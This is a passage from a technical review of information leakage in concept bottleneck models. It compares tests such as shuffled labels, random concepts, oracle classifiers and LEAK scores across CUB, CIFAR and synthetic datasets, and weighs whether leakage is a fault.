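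Margeloiu and colleagues considered the other two training schemes about as accurate as the true rating. However, the sequential model had a lower error than the true rating for nine of the ten ratings and the same error for the other. For the sixth rating, its error was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the true rating, with standard deviations below 0.01. Some of the extra information in the predicted ratings may be harmless, because a model can mark a borderline case with a rating such as 1.6, while a radiologist gives only whole numbers.

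The last column shows that the method would miss leakage in the full models. The ten true ratings together predict the grade far better than any of the models do, so no model can exceed them.

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels affected the concept scores on CUB's bird photographs. The wing pattern score responded to pixels across the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that existing methods for tracing pixels may not suit concept bottlenecks, so this is weaker evidence than the x-ray errors.

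### Irrelevant concepts that predict the class

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the leak persists even when the concept layer is trained separately rather than jointly. They trained models to classify MNIST handwritten digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a classifier that used the true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

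The concept network was trained first and then frozen. A second network, trained to predict odd or even from the concept network's two outputs, was right 69% of the time.

The concept network was trained without any images of 4s or 5s, so its scores could not represent what those digits look like. But the scores still varied smoothly with the pixels, and the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images differ most. The second network could therefore use the scores as a rough measure of an image's position along this direction, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

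The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to meaning. In an artificial dataset with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, predicting the class from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, while predicting it from the model's concept scores gave 95.9%. When Mahinpei and colleagues kept the same concepts and labels but used a sigmoid function to restrict the scores to between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%.

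### Random concepts with yes-or-no labels

Rounding the scores to yes or no seems likely to solve the problem, since a "no" for every image would have carried no information. To test this with more concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues created random concepts that had true labels. Each concept was a random plane through the space of pixel values, and an image had the concept if it lay on one side of the plane. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7. They compared the yes-or-no labels with the scores of a network trained to predict them, averaging over ten runs.

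| Random concepts | Yes-or-no labels (%) | Predicted scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76 | 59.16 |
| 2 | 65.31 | 71.57 |
| 10 | 73.29 | 82.69 |
| 100 | 78.27 | 92.39 |

Even with yes-or-no labels for meaningless concepts, accuracy reaches 78%. Each label gives one fact about where the image lies, and ten labels can distinguish up to 1,024 regions.

These figures may overstate how well arbitrary yes-or-no concepts work in general. The planes' coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 1, so none was negative, and every concept mostly measured the total amount of ink. The even digits here were 0 and 6, which usually take more ink than the odd digits, 1 and 7. The concepts also largely repeat one another, which would explain why the yes-or-no column hardly rises between 50 concepts (78.18%) and 100.

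### Retraining on shuffled labels

Park applied the shuffled-label control to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in November 2026. Each training image kept its class but received all the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image, so labels that usually occur together stayed together. Park then retrained the whole model with the same settings. Without leakage, accuracy should fall to chance.

All four models used a frozen CLIP backbone. Three pass binary concept values to the final layer: the ordinary hard CBM; the stochastic CBM, which also models correlations between concepts; and Park's own latent class model (LC-CBM), which groups images by typical combinations of concepts. The fourth, LF-CBM, passes continuous scores. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%.

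| Model | Original labels (%) | Shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LC-CBM | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| Hard CBM | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic CBM | 64.3 | 5.0 |
| LF-CBM | 64.8 | 65.3 |

LC-CBM and the hard CBM pass. The stochastic CBM leaks slightly. LF-CBM fails completely, since destroying all connection between labels and images does not lower its accuracy. The results on CIFAR-10 are similar, with the hard and stochastic models at about 13% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

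LF-CBM normally filters out concepts that its concept layer fails to reproduce. Park had to switch this filter off to run the test, because it would have removed every concept. A user who kept the filter would have noticed the problem, so the result does not show what LF-CBM would do with bad labels in practice.

The results on random projections largely explain the 65.3%, since a linear layer trained to match shuffled scores learns 892 more or less arbitrary directions. LF-CBM's final layer therefore does not need meaningful scores, but it may still use them when the labels are correct.

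A hard CBM that passes the shuffling test could still reach high accuracy with a long list of irrelevant concepts. The test uses shuffled labels, which leave a concept layer with scores that barely vary between images. The labels for random planes are also meaningless, but they depend on the image, and they carried information about the class even as binary values.

Park's other test does examine the model trained on the original labels. It replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct values and measures class accuracy again. If the final layer uses the concepts as named, correct values should raise accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1%. On CIFAR-10, LF-CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% when Park set 50 of its 143 concepts to their correct values.

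That fall is good evidence that LF-CBM relies on more than whether each concept is present, but part of it could come from unfamiliar inputs. Park sets each revealed score to the average for training images with the same label, and the final layer was not trained on such averages. The "correct" values for these datasets also come from CLIP, not from people, so they include any errors CLIP makes.

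### The oracle classifier

Schmalwasser and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by using Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. The program that draws each image sets the object's shape, colour and texture, so the concept labels are certain. Each of the 36 combinations, such as "red striped square", is a separate class, so the three attributes fully determine the class.

This makes it possible to write down the correct final layer instead of training one. The oracle classifier applies the rule that "red", "striped" and "square" together mean "red striped square". Suppose a faulty concept layer gives high "red" scores to blue objects and high "blue" scores to red ones. A trained final layer would learn to map high "red" scores to blue and still classify every object correctly, while the oracle classifier would get every red and every blue object wrong.

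Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept layers in eight ways and tested each with both final layers. They kept the concept labels correct and varied the images for the first four rows of the table, then used the task's own images and varied the labels for the last four.

| Source of the concept layer's training data | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Trained final layer (%) | Oracle classifier (%) |
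|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Correct labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
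| Labels from an object detector (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained final layer has almost perfect accuracy in every row. The oracle classifier's accuracy ranges from 100% to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. For the model that learned its concepts from out-of-domain images, reading each score as its concept's name suggests gives the right class only a fifth of the time, so its trained final layer must be using the scores in some other way.

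Concept accuracy is a poor guide to these results. A layer with 70% concept accuracy supports 99% accuracy with the oracle, while a layer with 85% supports only 4%. In the first case, the learned concept vectors point in almost the same direction as the correct ones (average cosine 0.97), so the scores probably rank the images correctly and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" is wrong. In the second, each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from most images. A layer that hardly ever predicts "yes" is then right most of the time but cannot identify an object.

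A low cosine similarity can also be misleading. The model trained on randomly flipped labels reached 98% with the oracle, even though its concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the correct ones. Two very different concept vectors can give the same scores on every image if the backbone's vectors do not vary in every direction.

A perfect oracle result shows that the rule works on the scores, but not that the trained final layer follows it. The test also requires a known rule, which exists for coloured shapes but not for most real tasks.

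#### Concepts learned from the wrong images

The fall to 21% is due to covariate shift, in which the images change but the meaning of the concept does not. "Striped" means the same for an abstract pattern as for a small square on a white background, but the backbone may represent the two so differently that a boundary learned on one fails on the other. The same failure can happen in many post-hoc CBMs because they learn concepts from a separate collection such as Broden.

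Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation. Let $J_{\text{aux}}$ be the concept layer's expected absolute error on the images it learned from and $J_{\text{task}}$ its error on the task. Then, with high probability,

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}} .$$

Here $\hat d$ measures how different the two sets of images are, $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images, and $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the combined error of the best single concept layer for both sets. A simple classifier, trained on backbone vectors to tell the two sets apart, is used to estimate $\hat d$. If it misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. So $\hat d$ is 0 when the classifier can't distinguish the sets ($\epsilon = 0.5$) and 1.6 when it errs on 10% of the images.

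This estimate needs no concept labels for the task, which makes it practical. Across pairs of image sets from Elements, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9, and in a comparison between CUB and Broden it was above 0.85. The estimate is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. When the classifier separates the sets perfectly, $\tfrac12\hat d$ is 1, and the bound allows any error for scores between 0 and 1. The argument also treats $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ as negligible because the concept's definition is the same for both sets, but one linear layer may not fit both even then.

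#### Labels with consistent mistakes

The failures in the last three rows come from wrong labels. A few random mistakes do little harm because they largely cancel out, but consistent mistakes don't. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, the concept layer will learn to detect water.

For a linear concept layer (with or without a sigmoid), Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition exactly. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label that the layer learned from, $c^*(x)$ the true label and $z(x)$ the backbone's vector. After training on the $\tilde c$ labels, the gradient of the true error is proportional to

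$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, z(x)^\top\big].$$

If this is zero, no change to the layer would improve its fit to the true labels. That happens when the labels are right or when their errors are not systematically related to the backbone's activations.

Random flips do not quite satisfy this condition, because the average error depends on whether the concept is present. With 25% of labels flipped, the average error is −0.25 for images with the concept and +0.25 for images without it. The average labels are still 0.75 and 0.25, respectively, so the layer learns scores that are less confident but fall on the correct side of one half. This is consistent with its concept accuracy of 98%.

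Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the average correlation between labelling errors and activations for all three labelling models. It was lowest for the object detector, Grounding DINO, at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, so they suggest preferring the detector. Yet the oracle classifier's scores put the models in the opposite order, with 4% for the detector's labels and 78% for DINOv3's. Differences of about 0.01 in the correlation look too small to justify choosing one labelling model over another.

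The 4% is not a fair estimate of how VLG-CBM performs on photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues say it failed because these images show geometric shapes on a white background instead. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but rarely detected many of the other concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* offers some support for this explanation. On Shapes3d, a set of rendered 3D scenes, only 18% of the detector's "yes" labels were right (its precision), compared with 97% on CUB. The CUB figure may overstate the detector's precision, because if it looked only for concepts linked to an image's own species, as in VLG-CBM's original procedure, it would have almost no chance of reporting a wrong one.

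### Measuring leakage directly

Other measures quantify the extra information in the scores. Suppose a model has to tell gulls from hawks, with equal numbers of each, using two concepts. "Webbed feet" is true for every gull and no hawk. "Facing left" is true for half of each species, so it doesn't help tell them apart. But the model's score for "facing left" tends to be higher for gulls, and a classifier using only that score correctly identifies 90% of the birds in each species.

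The score contains about 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit, whereas the true value of "facing left" contains none. This excess is called concept-task leakage. The score also contains about 0.53 bits of information about whether the bird has webbed feet, although the true labels for the two concepts share none. Excess information about another concept is called interconcept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found interconcept leakage in artificial data with three independent concepts, where each concept's score predicted the other two concepts better than chance.

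The LEAK score, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, covers the whole list. It ranks the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, it trains one linear classifier on the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. With $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{model}}$ as their F1 scores,

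$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_\ell^{\text{model}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\,0\big), \qquad Z = 1-\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_\ell^{\text{true}} .$$

In the bird example, the weakest concept is "facing left", with F1 scores of about 0.5 using true labels and 0.9 using the model's scores. Both classifiers are perfect when given both concepts, so $Z = 1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and LEAK is $0.4/(2 \times 0.25) = 0.8$. A LEAK of 0 means the model's scores never beat the true labels, and 1 is the maximum.

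Like the random-concept test, LEAK trains a new classifier, so it cannot show how the model's own final layer uses the concept scores. The results of the two tests can agree well. On Shapes3d, where the task is to find a red pill-shaped object, LF-CBM had a class F1 of 0.96 and a LEAK of 0.64, although its concept scores were poor. The results with random concepts would lead one to expect this combination of accurate classification and poor concept scores.

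On CUB, LF-CBM classified birds almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels, with a class F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.69. It was much worse at predicting concepts, with an area under the curve of only 0.25 compared with 0.91. The study describes this as an ROC area, for which guessing would give 0.5, but the values look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing gives roughly the share of images that have the concept. LF-CBM was identifying birds with concept scores that hardly matched the concepts' names, but its LEAK was 0.01.

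The likely reason is that CUB's true labels nearly determine the species. A classifier given those labels is so accurate that predictions from the model's scores almost never do better, and LEAK counts every shortfall as zero. The knee x-rays had the same problem when Margeloiu and colleagues used all ten ratings. A model can also have a low LEAK because it has learned almost nothing. On Shapes3d, for example, VLG-CBM had a LEAK of 0.06 and a class F1 of 0.52.

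Leakage can be defined as the information that the scores $s$ add about the class $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known, written $I(y; s \mid c)$. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the class that remains given $c$. Elements is an extreme case because that uncertainty is zero, so the measure is zero however bad the scores are. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied an information-theoretic measure from Makonnen and colleagues to their first four models and got between 0.004 and 0.005 for all of them, including the one that scored 21% with the oracle classifier.

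Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried a leakage measure called NICC. It was highest (0.56) for the model with perfect concepts and lowest (0.41) for the model with out-of-domain concepts. They infer that faithfulness and leakage are separate properties, so a researcher deciding whether to believe a CBM's explanations needs to check both.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage, which most of this literature treats as a fault. The defense is reasonable when the concept list is incomplete, as most lists are.

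An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that leakage can raise a model's accuracy above what its concepts alone allow. They generated three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and defined the class as whether at least two were true. They then left the third concept out of the bottleneck. The first two concepts determine the class when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, a prediction based on them alone is a guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an ROC area of about 0.75, so both carried some of the missing information.

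This is a clear gain if only predictive accuracy matters. A doctor may well prefer a model that is right 90% of the time to one limited to the information in two named findings.

Leakage can also help diagnose a poor concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a classifier that uses the continuous scores with one that uses yes-or-no values. If the continuous scores do much better, the list is probably incomplete or largely irrelevant to the task, and an expert can look for better concepts.

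However, the explanations become much less reliable. In the three-concept experiment, the weights no longer reflected how important each concept was. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a predicted "increase in tremors" can strongly indicate Parkinson's disease in a model even if tremors and Parkinson's don't go together in the data, because the score may also contain other information. A reader cannot tell which part of the score's weight comes from tremors.

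Correcting concepts by hand can also lower accuracy. Suppose a score of 0.27 for "has wings" also encodes the species. If a user changes the score to 1 because the bird plainly has wings, the correction erases the information about species. LF-CBM's falling accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern.

But leakage does not always make corrections less useful. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* cites earlier work in which leakage made a model more robust to corrections. Park tested concept embedding models, which give the final layer 16 numbers for each concept instead of one, leaving far more room for extra information. On CIFAR-10, the embedding model was more accurate than a hard CBM before corrections (70.8% against 68.8%), but less accurate on average while a user corrected the concepts one by one (79.1% against 81.9%). When Park added latent classes,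 so that correcting one concept also updated the others, the embedding model's accuracy rose to 74.4% before corrections and 87.2% on average during them.

So a model with extra information can still benefit from corrections if it handles them well. Park did not run the shuffling test on the embedding models, so we don't know how much of their accuracy comes from leakage. Better corrections would not fix the explanations, because the final layer would still receive information that the concept names do not fully describe.

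A possible compromise is to add an unnamed unit for the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with their two-concept model, hoping the unit would learn the missing concept and keep it out of the named scores. It did so unreliably, and the two named scores still predicted the missing concept with areas under the curve of 0.68 and 0.69, only slightly below the earlier 0.75. Adding a unit is not enough, since nothing in the training makes the model use it for the missing concept.

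The better choice depends on why someone wants a bottleneck. Leakage is harmless if the model only has to be accurate, but an ordinary network would do the same job. If a doctor will act on the model's explanations, lower accuracy from concepts that match their names may be better than higher accuracy from scores that nobody can interpret. Developers could report both the accuracy with the model's own scores and the accuracy that true concept values allow, so that users can see how much of the performance the named concepts could account for.
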